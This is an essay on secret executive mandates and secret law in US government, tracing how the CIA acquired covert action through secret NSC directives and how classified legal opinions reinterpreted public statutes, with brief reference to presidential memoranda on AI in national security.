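# Secret executive mandates for government use of AI, and the case for public charters

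## Where a government body's functions come from, and how a directive can be secret

A secret executive mandate is a set of tasks and powers that a president, minister or council gives to a government body in an instruction the public cannot read. Governments have long used such instructions for intelligence and military work, and the United States now uses them for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Since 2024, US presidents have set the rules for AI in national security through memoranda to their officials, publishing much of the text and keeping some of it secret.

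A *function* is a task assigned to a government body, such as breaking foreign codes or testing AI models. A body's *mandate* is all of its functions and the powers it has to perform them, whatever documents they come from. In a statute, the *function clause* sets out what the body is for. Congress can write it as a closed list or leave it open-ended, as it did in 1947 when it let the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, assign the Central Intelligence Agency "other functions". The alternative to a secret mandate is a *public charter*, a published, binding document that states a body's functions, limits, lines of authority and oversight, and that nobody can enlarge in secret.

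*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity* describes *national security systems* as the country's most sensitive computer systems, which process classified information and support military and intelligence missions. The legal definition, in title 44 of the US Code, matters here because AI on a national security system comes under different rules from AI in a benefits office, for example.

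### The legal ladder

A mandate in US law can draw on six kinds of document, and those lower down generally depend on those above for their force.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Must the government publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The states and Congress, by ratification and amendment | Every branch of government | Yes |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone within its terms, agencies included | Yes |
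| Executive order | The president | Agencies and officials; private persons mostly indirectly | Yes, with an exception for orders that bind only agencies and officials |
| Presidential directive | The president | The agencies and officials it addresses | Not unless the president decides that it has general legal effect |
| Agency policy | An agency head or a committee of agencies | Agency staff; a formal rule can also bind the public | Only if it has general legal effect |
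| Contract | An agency and a company | The two parties | No general duty |

The president's instruments rank in the middle. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a legal primer for the research staff of Congress, explains that an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the president holds under Article II of the Constitution or that Congress has delegated. Congress can repeal an order that rests on delegated power, as it did in 2005 with a 1912 order creating a naval petroleum reserve, or refuse to fund it. A statute cannot override the president where the Constitution gives a power to him alone. The Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that Congress could not make the State Department issue passports contradicting the president's position on who is sovereign over Jerusalem. Presidents often base national security directives on their own constitutional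 powers, so the ranking is least certain in national security, where secrecy is most common.

A recent directive shows how a president can use statutory authority to give functions to officials. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), President Trump cited two statutes as his authority and named the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) "National Manager" for national security systems. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects US codes. As National Manager, its director may issue emergency directives to other agencies about the systems they run. Trump also re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which is made up of officials, and ordered agencies to comply with what it issues.

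Private companies are outside this chain of command, and agencies impose requirements on them largely through contracts. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, Trump told agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" so that no company could disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The memorandum binds officials, and companies take on its requirements when they sign those contracts.

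Congress can also take back authority that a president has given an agency, but only if it knows about the directive that granted it. In 1984 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the NSA control over all government computer systems holding "sensitive but unclassified" information. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, then extended the agency's authority to systems outside government. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), by EPIC, a privacy group that sues for such documents, says Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act reaffirmed that a civilian standards agency was responsible for unclassified, non-military government systems and limited the NSA's role in those systems to technical assistance.

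### Publication and legal force

Congress created the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, in 1935. The *Federal Register Act*, available from the National Archives, requires the government to publish proclamations and executive orders in the *Register*, except those that lack "general applicability and legal effect" or that bind only federal agencies and officials. It also requires publication of other documents that the president determines to have general applicability and legal effect. The exception for orders that bind only agencies and officials makes some sense, because officials can get an order from their superiors, while citizens need some way to read the rules they must obey.

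For anything titled an executive order, practice is stricter than the statute. A regulation in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), *Documents required to be filed for public inspection and published*, requires publication of every order in the numbered series, including those that concern only officials. A national security directive is exempt because it has another title and goes to officials. Richards cites an argument by the legal scholar Kevin Stack that a president can avoid publication by calling an order something else. But some statutes grant the president a power only if he publishes the instrument that uses it, and a government that enforces a rule without adequate notice may violate due process. A secret directive is therefore a poor tool for commanding the public, though it works well enough for commanding an agency.

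Security directives grew out of policy papers that National Security Council staff began writing soon after the council was created in 1947. Most presidents since have renamed the series. Reagan signed 325 National Security Decision Directives and Clinton signed 75 Presidential Decision Directives; Trump's are called National Security Presidential Memoranda. Relyea (2008) found in *Presidential Directives*, another report for Congress, that presidents usually classified the directives at the highest level and that the public could read them only after many years, usually at a presidential library.

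In *The Use of Presidential Directives to Make and Implement U.S. Policy* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, reported that presidents issued at least 1,042 directives between 1961 and 1988, of which 247 were publicly available. The auditors then asked for George H. W. Bush's directives and received none. Council staff wrote that they would advise the president to claim executive privilege if Congress pressed even for titles, numbers and summaries.

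Later presidents have published more, though unevenly. By EPIC's count, President Biden released almost all of his 25 memoranda. Trump had released all but one of the eight from his second term by October 22, 2025, while most of the 36 from his first term remained unpublished. These differences come from each president's choices, not from anything in the publication statute.

In the Justice Department's view, an unpublished presidential directive can bind officials as firmly as an executive order. In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss, then head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the White House counsel that the legal effect of a president's instruction depends on its substance, not its form or title. He cited a 1945 opinion that had treated an informal letter from Franklin Roosevelt as a directive with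 the force of law. He added that, unless its text provides otherwise, a directive stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a later president acts.

The General Accounting Office had taken nearly the opposite position eight years earlier. Its auditors doubted that security directives had the force of law, because presidents classified them, often used them for broad guidance, and did not appear to issue them under statutes. But the auditors had seen only five summaries, and their point about statutes does not apply to a directive like NSPM-12, in which the president names the statutes he relies on. Moss was writing about a directive that the White House was considering for publication, so he had no reason to ask whether a directive could bind outsiders who cannot read it. That omission matters less for an agency's mandate, where the question is whether officials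 must obey.

Not every presidential memorandum is a directive. In the Department of Justice's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009), government lawyers concluded that an undated memorandum from President Johnson bound nobody, because Johnson had not issued it as a directive and no one at the time had understood it to have legal effect. A directive that a president does issue can last for decades. National Security Directive 42, one of the five that the auditors of 1992 knew only from a summary, stood for almost 36 years, from July 1990 until Trump's NSPM-12 revoked it.

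### Classification

Most secret directives are secret because someone has classified them, under a system that presidents largely created. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly said the president's power to classify comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress, though only in remarks that did not decide the cases. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the working rules.

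Under that order, the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials designated by the president may classify information, and they may delegate this power in writing. The classifier must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The classifier marks the information "Confidential" if the expected damage is neither serious nor exceptionally grave, "Secret" if it is serious, and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave. The classifier also sets a date or event for release, normally within 10 years and at most 25. Only matters such as the identity of human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction may be withheld for longer.

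The information must also fall within one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence activities, foreign relations, technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities of systems. An agency's functions are not on the list, so an official who wants to classify a function has to argue that naming it would expose something that is, such as an intelligence activity. This may not be hard, because the categories are so broad.

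Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Because the ban depends on motive, its wording allows an official who sincerely expects harm from disclosure to classify a document that also describes unlawful conduct. The ban is also hard to enforce from outside. The order encourages challenges to improper classification, with a right of appeal to an interagency panel, but the people it encourages are authorized holders of the information, who can already read it.

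### Classified, withheld, or public with an annex

From outside, an unpublished text looks much the same whatever the reason for its absence. The legal position differs.

A classified document should carry its classification level, the classifier's identity, the reason for classification and a release date. Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 of October 2012, on cyber operations, was classified. The NSA refused EPIC's request for it, and the public first read it in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a copy that Edward Snowden had leaked.

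A withheld document is unclassified, but the government declines to publish it. No official has to describe any damage that disclosure would cause, and no release date applies. Four of the five summaries that the auditors examined in 1992 were withheld in this way. The White House had sent them to the agencies concerned but had not published them, and the auditors got copies through Congress. The Freedom of Information Act opens agency records to anyone who asks, subject to exemptions, but a presidential directive may not qualify as an agency record. A federal district court ruled that one did not when EPIC sued for National Security Presidential Directive 54, a classified cybersecurity directive of 2008. EPIC appealed, and the NSA released the text in 2014, with minor redactions, five years after the first request.

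In the remaining case, the president publishes the main document but withholds a classified annex. Trump provided for such an annex in NSPM-11. Under Obama's classification order, when only a small part of a document is classified, officials should put that part in an addendum whenever practicable. Readers can see most of the text and know that an annex exists, but they cannot tell whether it contains operational detail or adds a function, so they cannot treat the public part as the whole mandate. Directive 54 gives some reason for caution, because once EPIC obtained the directive, it found significant differences from the description the government had published of the cybersecurity program in it.

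A public order can also depend on a secret definition. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that introduced the category "covered frontier model". Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that under the order, officials set the threshold through a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. Only people with clearance can read the test that determines which models the order covers.

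A government can keep a text secret from the public but share it with Congress. Before a covert action, US law requires the president to approve a written finding, which is classified, and report it to the intelligence committees, as Relyea explains. Security directives had no such routine in 1991, when the auditors asked the main defense, foreign affairs and spending committees of both houses, along with the House intelligence committee. None of these committees regularly received copies, and three said they learned of a directive only when the executive branch happened to cite it by number. An agency can therefore carry out a function that a committee knows about but the public does not, or one that neither knows about. The case for public charters depends on which parts of a mandate a government may hide, and from whom.

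## Open-ended function clauses: how the CIA came to run covert operations

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the best-documented case of an agency that gained a major function through secret directives. Congress created it in July 1947 to coordinate and evaluate intelligence. Five months later it had Top Secret orders to run propaganda campaigns abroad, and by June 1948 its orders also covered sabotage and help for guerrillas. Officials use the term *covert action* for operations like these, which are meant to influence events in other countries while hiding the US government's part in them. Espionage, by contrast, is the secret collection of information. Congress had not mentioned covert action in the statute, and few members of Congress knew about the orders.

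### The clause and its source

In the National Security Act of 1947, Congress gave the CIA five functions. The first four were to advise the National Security Council on the government's intelligence activities, to recommend how to coordinate them, to evaluate intelligence and distribute it within the government, and to provide services for the existing intelligence agencies to share. The fifth was to "perform such other functions and duties related to intelligence affecting the national security" that the council "may from time to time direct". Congress also denied the agency police powers and any role in internal security.

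The fifth function came almost word for word from a presidential letter. Truman (1946), in *Harry S. Truman to the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy*, set up the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, with staff borrowed from those three departments. He told its director to perform "such other functions and duties" as the president and a supervising committee of cabinet secretaries might direct. The phrase made little difference in the letter, since a president can add to his own instructions at any time. In the statute, the same phrase let the council give the agency functions that might otherwise have needed an act of Congress.

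The White House had wanted Congress to spend as little time as possible on the CIA. *Central Intelligence*, by the agency's historian (Warner, 2001), explains that the bill was mainly meant to unify the armed forces, and that Truman's aides feared that if they gave details about the CIA, Congress would demand the same for the Army and Navy. But the short text made members suspicious, and they debated almost every word of it before adding passages from Truman's letter. A commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, which investigated the CIA in 1975, concluded in *The Sources of CIA Authority* that the House had listed the functions so that no president could change the basic ones without going back to Congress. However, the list the House copied from the letter included the open-ended item.

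Members had some warning. In June 1947 Representative Clarence Brown asked Lieutenant General Hoyt Vandenberg, who had led the Central Intelligence Group until the month before, whether the provision was so broad that "you could do about anything". Vandenberg said yes. Brown then asked if that included direct activities of almost any nature, and Vandenberg said it did, within foreign intelligence and if the three departments agreed. A later witness, who had drafted Truman's letter, called the provision a "loophole" and advised the committee to leave it out. These exchanges appear in a statement that Mitchell Rogovin, the CIA's special counsel, gave to a House committee in 1975. The agency's director, Stansfield Turner, sent the statement to the Senate two years later (Turner, 1977, *Letter to Honorable John McClellan from Stansfield Turner*).

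The committee kept the provision. Several witnesses had asked for flexibility because the country had little experience of peacetime intelligence. The Rockefeller Commission found that nobody in the hearings or floor debates discussed the limits of the council's power to add functions. Clark Clifford, a White House lawyer who helped write the act, told Senate investigators in 1975 that its drafters had kept it general because it was the first law of its kind.

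### What each directive added

Officials were planning covert operations before the CIA existed. The Church Committee, the Senate panel led by Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, traced the idea to a suggestion by the secretary of war in late 1946. By the summer of 1947, senior officials assumed the United States would conduct such operations, but no department wanted to run them. Truman assigned psychological warfare to the State Department on November 24, 1947. George Marshall, the secretary of state, objected that exposure would embarrass his department and discredit American foreign policy, and Truman reversed the decision within three weeks of making it.

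The CIA's director, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, did not want the job either. He thought psychological warfare was military work, and that Congress would have to authorize both the operations and the spending. The council chose his agency anyway. A third of the CIA's staff had served in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime agency that had combined espionage with sabotage and propaganda. The CIA was also attractive because it had unvouchered funds, which it could spend without the usual accounting, so nobody would have to ask Congress for a separate appropriation.

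The resulting directive, NSC 4-A of December 17, 1947, was a Top Secret annex to an order about open information programs. It made the director responsible for covert psychological operations and for keeping them consistent with foreign policy, but set no procedure for approving them. Within months the CIA had a radio transmitter and a secret printing plant in Germany, and had begun assembling a fleet of balloons to drop leaflets into Eastern Europe. It also used its new authority to try to influence the 1948 Italian election.

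A communist coup in Czechoslovakia and a war scare in Washington soon led to pressure for broader covert action. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed a capability for political warfare, which could include direct intervention in foreign elections. The National Security Council responded in June 1948 with NSC 10/2. According to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the directive covered propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition, and subversion of hostile states, including help for underground resistance movements and guerrillas. Officials were to plan each operation so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The council excluded espionage, counterespionage, and open fighting by regular forces from its definition of covert operations.

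Later directives enlarged this mandate or changed the procedure for using it.

| Directive | Date | What it added | Who reviewed operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC 4-A | December 1947 | Covert psychological operations | No set procedure; the CIA's director consulted State and Defense |
| NSC 10/2 | June 1948 | Political and economic warfare, sabotage, support for guerrillas | A panel that could review proposals but not approve them |
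| NSC 10/5 | October 1951 | Worldwide expansion and more authority over guerrilla warfare | A larger panel, for a time |
| NSC 5412 | March 1954 | A duty to coordinate plans with State and Defense | An interdepartmental coordinating board |
| NSC 5412/2 | December 1955 | Stated aims, such as reducing communist control over "any areas of the world" | The "Special Group", with representatives of the president and the two secretaries |
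| NSDM 40 | February 1970 | Support for US policy abroad generally, with no mention of communism; a yearly review | The "40 Committee", made up of senior officials |

Very few people saw any of these texts. The minutes listed in the State Department's *Psychological and Political Warfare* name nine men at the meeting that approved NSC 10/2. Truman was not among them, though his staff prepared a summary for him the next day. The Church Committee's *The President's Office* reported that Congress had not seen the council's intelligence directives until recently. Critics called them the intelligence agencies' "secret charter". Even the Special Group's name was secret, and President Johnson's aides changed it in 1964 because a book had revealed it.

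The CIA also came to judge what it could do by the directives rather than the statute. In 1962 its general counsel wrote that its activities were subject to no limits beyond those "broadly set forth in NSC 5412/2". The Church Committee quoted him in *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, part of its inquiry into assassination plots. A member of Congress who had read every public law on the CIA would not have known that this limit existed. The directives did not always bind the president either. In 1970 Nixon told the CIA to promote a military coup in Chile and to keep the matter from the 40 Committee.

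### How a small reserve became a permanent organization

NSC 10/2 created a separate unit inside the CIA, soon named the Office of Policy Coordination. The secretary of state chose its head, and the unit took its instructions from State and Defense, largely bypassing the CIA's director. The men who set it up expected to control it closely. At a meeting in August 1948, Kennan said he would want specific knowledge of every operation's objectives, and of its methods when they involved political decisions. He had in mind a small facility that might go unused for years.

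According to the Church Committee, the office had 302 staff, seven overseas stations and a budget of $4.7 million in 1949. By 1952 it had 2,812 staff, 3,142 contract personnel overseas, 47 stations and a budget of $82 million. Kennan told the committee in 1975 that "it did not work out at all the way I had conceived it".

The Korean War accounts for much of the growth, since the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted paramilitary operations in Korea and China. But the committee also blamed the directives, which called for more activity in broad terms and gave no firm guidelines for approving it. From 1949 to 1952 the CIA's director could approve projects on his own authority. The office's internal incentives also encouraged growth. It needed a regular budget for its permanent staff and justified that budget by the number of projects it expected to run, and officers were promoted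 for starting and managing projects.

Later presidents tightened the reviews, but most operations still did not go through them. Senior officials approved 163 covert actions under Kennedy and 142 under Johnson up to February 1967. Yet the Church Committee estimated that the Special Group and its successors had individually considered only 14 percent of the several thousand projects the CIA had undertaken since 1961. The CIA judged the rest to be cheaper and less risky.

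### Was it lawful?

Government lawyers set out their defense most fully in two documents. *Constitutional and Legal Basis for So-Called Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency* (1962), a Justice Department memorandum, conceded that no statute specifically authorized any agency to conduct covert cold-war activities, but pointed out that no statute generally prohibited it. In his 1975 statement, Rogovin argued that the CIA's authority had three sources, each sufficient on its own: the 1947 act, ratification by Congress, and the president's own constitutional power.

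Under the act's fifth function, a new task had to be "related to intelligence". The Justice Department lawyers wrote that it "could perhaps be argued" that covert action met this test, because it might require close coordination with espionage, use the same agents and contacts, and produce useful information. Rogovin argued more confidently that the House committee had heard how broad the language was and had enacted it anyway, giving the CIA the same powers as the Central Intelligence Group.

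This is a fair reading of the words taken alone, but almost anything the government does abroad can produce useful information, so the requirement would exclude very little. The reading also fits poorly with the House's reason for listing the functions, which was to stop presidents from changing them. Vandenberg had confined his answer to foreign intelligence, and the council distinguished covert operations from espionage in NSC 10/2. The comparison with the Central Intelligence Group is weak too. Rogovin said that covert action had been one of the group's functions, but the Church Committee found that the group never carried out a covert operation. Warner (1994), in *The CIA under Harry Truman*, adds that in 1945 the government had abandoned its wartime capability for subversive operations. Members who copied the 1946 wording therefore had no existing practice of covert action to draw on.

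The CIA's own lawyers doubted the statutory argument. On September 25, 1947, two months after Truman signed the act, the agency's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, sent Hillenkoetter a Secret memorandum on the subject. According to a later CIA description, the agency's legal position that year was that it would be difficult to find a specific charter for covert action in the act. Houston was well placed to judge because, according to the CIA's *History of the Office*, he had been a principal drafter of the proposal on which Congress based the agency.

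Despite his doubts, the agency told the secretary of defense in 1947 that it would conduct such operations on two conditions, according to the Justice Department. The National Security Council had to adopt the policy and assign the work to the CIA, and Congress had to provide the money. The council could meet the first condition in secret. The second would give Congress a veto only if Congress knew what it was paying for.

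When Congress learns what an agency is doing and keeps funding it, courts may treat the funding as approval. The leading case is *Brooks v. Dewar* (1941). A 1934 statute put the secretary of the interior in charge of grazing on federal land but did not say he could require licenses. He required them anyway and charged fees. The Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified this by repeatedly appropriating money from the fees. Government lawyers argued that Congress had likewise ratified covert action, which it had funded every year since the CIA's early days.

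There is evidence that some members of Congress knew about the CIA's covert operations. Rogovin noted that in April 1948 Hillenkoetter told the House Armed Services Committee that the CIA needed new legislation for purposes that included research on explosives, buying printing presses for agents, and supplying resistance movements in countries that an enemy had overrun. CIA directors also regularly briefed a few subcommittees, and Allen Dulles wrote in 1957 that the agency had never denied them any information.

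But the decision in the grazing case depended on how much Congress as a whole had known. The secretary had described the licenses in annual reports, officials had discussed the fees in hearings, and members had talked about them on the floor. For covert action, the Justice Department lawyers could say only that a few members of the appropriations committees knew the amount and purpose of the money. The rest of Congress knew in general terms that some of the CIA's budget went to "clandestine activities", a phrase that could equally mean espionage. The CIA Act of 1949 also let the government hide the agency's money in other departments' budgets and exempted the agency from disclosing its functions.

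The lawyers answered that secrecy "effectively" prevented Congress from making an express appropriation, so general knowledge in Congress and specific knowledge in a few committees should be enough. By that reasoning, the more closely the executive guarded a program, the less Congress had to know to approve it. This is hard to accept as a rule about consent, because it would let an agency acquire a function from Congress by telling a handful of members, who could not repeat what they had heard to the colleagues whose votes supplied the money.

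Ratification by Congress plausibly explains the CIA's authority in the mid-1970s. In 1974, after the press had reported on the CIA's operations in Chile, both houses voted down amendments that would have banned or restricted covert action, and by then members broadly knew what they were voting on. Ratification is a poor explanation for 1948, when the office was new and the council had only just written its orders.

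The executive's strongest argument rested on the president's own power. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court had called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. The Justice Department lawyers reasoned that if a president may meet force with force, he may also respond to covert activities in kind. Rogovin added that presidents had, by one count, sent troops abroad on their own authority more than 125 times. He argued that because covert action is rarely as drastic as military force, the power to use troops should include the power to send civilians.

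Historical precedent also supported him. Presidents appointed more than 100 special agents for foreign missions in the country's first century, and some of those missions were plainly covert. Tyler sent an agent to Britain in 1843 to influence public opinion without revealing whom he worked for. Grant sent an agent to western Canada in 1869 to encourage separation and union with the United States.

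Rogovin acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never decided whether a president may order an agency to conduct covert action. *Curtiss-Wright* concerned an arms embargo that Congress had authorized by joint resolution, so the Court did not need its broad language to decide the case. Sending an envoy with money to spend is also a much smaller undertaking than running an organization with 47 stations. A president can send an agent on his own authority, but he cannot pay thousands of people year after year without appropriations, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Troop deployments differ from covert action because Congress can generally see them and object.

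One of the Justice Department's examples supports the opposing view. In 1803 Congress gave Jefferson $2,500 for "extending the external commerce of the United States", a deliberately vague phrase that concealed the Lewis and Clark expedition into foreign territory. Jefferson explained the purpose to Congress and wrote that he regarded the appropriation as "giving the legislative sanction". He kept the expedition secret from foreign powers but still asked Congress first, which was roughly what Hillenkoetter recommended in 1947.

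More broadly, the critics objected to how the government had made the decision. The Church Committee's *The Foreign and Military Intelligence Operations of the United States* said that successive presidents had used the "elastic phrase" in the 1947 act to move the CIA into espionage, covert action and paramilitary operations, none of which Congress had explicitly authorized. The senators accepted that informal and tacit arrangements might be tolerable while secret activities were small or temporary. But they thought a permanent establishment needed clear law, and that officials had used secrecy to justify not having it.

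Together, the arguments make a reasonable case that a president could order particular covert operations in 1948, but a much weaker case that Congress had made such operations a standing function of the CIA. The distinction matters for any agency's mandate, because a president's power to act in an emergency does not settle who may create a permanent organization to carry out such actions.

### Congress catches up

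Congress first legislated directly on covert action in December 1974, when it passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment to the Foreign Assistance Act. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

The finding was meant to curb *plausible denial*, the practice of arranging operations so that the government could credibly disown them. Over time officials had extended this protection to the president. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, described the Special Group as a "circuit-breaker" that protected the president when operations went wrong. Bromley Smith, who had worked on the council's staff, recalled that the government could do certain things of which the president "was not advised". Henry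 Kissinger, then secretary of state, doubted that this had ever happened. After 1974 the president had to take responsibility for each operation, at least in front of the committees.

At first, six committees received the reports. The CIA's director did not feel obliged to inform them before an operation began, though he sometimes did. Although the amendment was meant to restrain covert action, it also gave the executive one of its better arguments that the practice was lawful, because lawyers could now cite the amendment as a sign that Congress accepted covert action.

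The Iran-Contra affair exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. President Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In December 1985 Reagan signed a finding that purported to approve, after the fact, the CIA's help with an arms shipment. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later destroyed the finding. Congress responded with the Intelligence Authorization Act of 1991, which is the basis of the present rules.

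The act defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Before authorizing a covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. He must put this determination, called a finding, in writing beforehand, or within 48 hours if he has to act at once, and he cannot approve an operation retroactively. The finding must name the agencies taking part, and it cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

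These rules apply to every agency, so a president cannot avoid them by giving the work to his own staff or to the military, though he may be able to by calling it something other than covert action. Congress left several activities out of the definition of covert action, including "traditional" military activities and those whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, and the boundaries are open to argument.

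Conner, in *Intelligence Oversight*, treats the 1991 act as a modest reform that gave a statutory basis to existing reporting rules. Congressional investigators had blamed Iran-Contra on people who disobeyed the law, not on defects in it. Conner's description fits the reporting rules, but the act also defined covert action and banned unlawful findings. Congress thereby set out for officials, in a public law, what covert action was and where it stopped, which it had failed to do in 1947. It had also tried and failed to pass a full charter for the intelligence agencies between 1978 and 1980.

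### An agency without a clause

Truman did not need an open-ended clause to create the NSA. He created it on October 24, 1952, with a Top Secret memorandum to the secretaries of state and defense that gave the agency control of the government's communications interception. The Church Committee, which called the memorandum an executive order, observed that the 1947 act had no explicit charter for military intelligence. Presidents and the council supplied one through orders and directives.

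For several years the government did not publicly acknowledge that the NSA existed. A 1959 law about the agency dealt mainly with staffing and provided that no law should require it to disclose its functions. Outsiders could read the CIA's statute and see that it left room for other functions, but the NSA's whole mandate was secret from the start.

### How the mechanism works

The same sequence can occur in any agency whose work the government can classify. Congress writes an open-ended clause, often with good reason, because it cannot foresee what the agency will need to do. The executive uses the clause to assign a new function by secret directive, and funds it from a budget that few legislators can read in detail. The agency hires people and develops a practice, which its lawyers can then cite as evidence of its authority. When the practice becomes public, Congress regulates it, and in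 doing so usually accepts that the agency may continue.

Each step makes the next one easier and reversal harder. In 1947 Congress could have refused covert action by deleting a line from the bill, as one witness advised. By 1974 it would have had to dismantle an organization that several presidents had come to rely on. Congress took 27 years to place its first direct limits on covert action and another 17 to define it. Secrecy accounts for much of the delay. When Reagan expanded the NSA's role in computer security in 1984, Congress knew about it and reversed the expansion within three years.

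Congress has since reworded the clause that led to the CIA's covert operations, but has left it open-ended. The CIA must still perform other functions related to intelligence, now at the direction of the president or the director of national intelligence.

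## Secret law: public statutes given undisclosed meanings

A government can also enlarge an agency's powers by secretly reinterpreting a public statute. The agency keeps the same functions, but a legal limit on how it performs them no longer means what the public and most of Congress think it means. After September 11, 2001, US government lawyers secretly reinterpreted the laws on surveillance and torture, and a court that meets in secret approved some of their interpretations of the surveillance laws.

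### What counts as secret law

*Secret law* consists of rules, or authoritative interpretations of rules, that bind or empower officials but that the public cannot read. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defines it as legal authorities that require compliance and are classified or otherwise unpublished. The definition appears in *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*, his Just Security summary of his 2015 study, *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*. In *The New Era of Secret Law*, a Brennan Center for Justice study, Goitein (2016) asks whether the government treats a text as binding and whether the text sets a standard for future conduct. She counts a law as secret if the public cannot read it, even if some members of Congress can.

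The definition leaves out most of what governments hide, such as the name of a surveillance target, which is a secret fact, and the surveillance itself, which is a secret operation. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, compares this with ordinary policing, where nobody minds that a judge issues a particular search warrant under seal, but few people would accept secret rules about when the police may search. Unpublished advice, such as a draft that urges one course of action, is not secret law either if officials are free to ignore it, but an unpublished legal opinion that agencies must follow is.

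*Secret Law Revisited* (Nelson 2019), a reply to the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, argues that obscure law is a different problem from secret law. A citizen can look up an obscure rule in a published code but has no way to look up a classified one.

Some people reject the term "secret law", though officials obey these texts whether or not they count as law. The Federation of American Scientists, whose representative testified at a 2008 Senate hearing on the subject, noted that one view expressed there was that "there is no such thing". That could be right in a philosophical sense if publication is part of what makes a rule law, as Lon Fuller held.

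All three branches of the US government produce secret law. The figures for Congress below are Rudesill's and the rest are Goitein's.

| Type | Who makes it | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Binding legal opinions | The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | At least 20 percent of its opinions from 1998 to 2013 were classified |
| Interpretations of surveillance law | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013 were still classified in 2016 |
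| Classified annexes with legal force | Congress | 94 annexes over 36 years |
| Secret international agreements | The executive branch and foreign governments | 807 from 2004 to 2014, or 42 percent of all agreements |
| Unannounced changes to executive orders | The president | Unknown |

The last type shows that a public text can mislead. In 2007 officials reassured Congress that a published executive order protected Americans abroad from surveillance without good cause. That December, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed part of an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, which said that a president who departs from an executive order has "modified or waived it" rather than violated it, and need not tell anyone. The published order could therefore remain unchanged after it had stopped restraining him.

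The Office of Legal Counsel is especially important because its interpretations bind the whole executive branch. Its head said in 2015 that even advice given orally or by email is binding. Courts can overrule the office, but many of the questions it decides never reach a court, and Goitein cites a finding that the office later modified or withdrew fewer than 6 percent of its interpretations. Michael Mukasey, a former attorney general, said the Justice Department could not prosecute someone for relying on one of the office's opinions, and CIA officers called parts of an opinion on torture a "Golden Shield". In practice, a few lawyers can suspend a criminal statute for as long as their opinion stands.

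The torture opinions were also examples of bad secret law. The office's lawyers told the White House that the president, as commander in chief, was not bound by the laws against torture. They also reasoned that pain had to be as intense as that of organ failure or death for inflicting it to count as torture. The White House ordered them not to show their work to the State Department, which would have objected. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, found the reasoning so poor that he withdrew two of the opinions.

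Senator Russ Feingold wrote in *Government in secret* (Los Angeles Times) that the administration followed one memorandum as the law on torture for nine months in 2003. The official who ran classification policy at the time told Feingold's committee that classifying the memorandum showed "either profound ignorance of or deep contempt for" the rules. It contained legal argument and no information that could have harmed national security if released.

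### Stellar Wind: setting a statute aside

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain communications of people in the United States without court orders, and to collect telephone and internet records in bulk, under a program code-named Stellar Wind. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required a court order for this kind of surveillance, and Congress had made the act and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting it. The act also had a wartime exception, which let the president act without an order for 15 days after a declaration of war.

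The White House chose one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, to justify the program. An unclassified 2009 report by the inspectors general of five agencies describes his main opinion, dated November 2, 2001. Yoo assumed that the Constitution gives the president power to conduct warrantless surveillance to defend the country. On that assumption, a statute that took this power away would raise serious constitutional doubts, and lawyers normally avoid reading a statute in a way that raises such doubts unless Congress has clearly required it. Yoo concluded that the 1978 act contained no such clear statement and therefore did not restrict the president's program.

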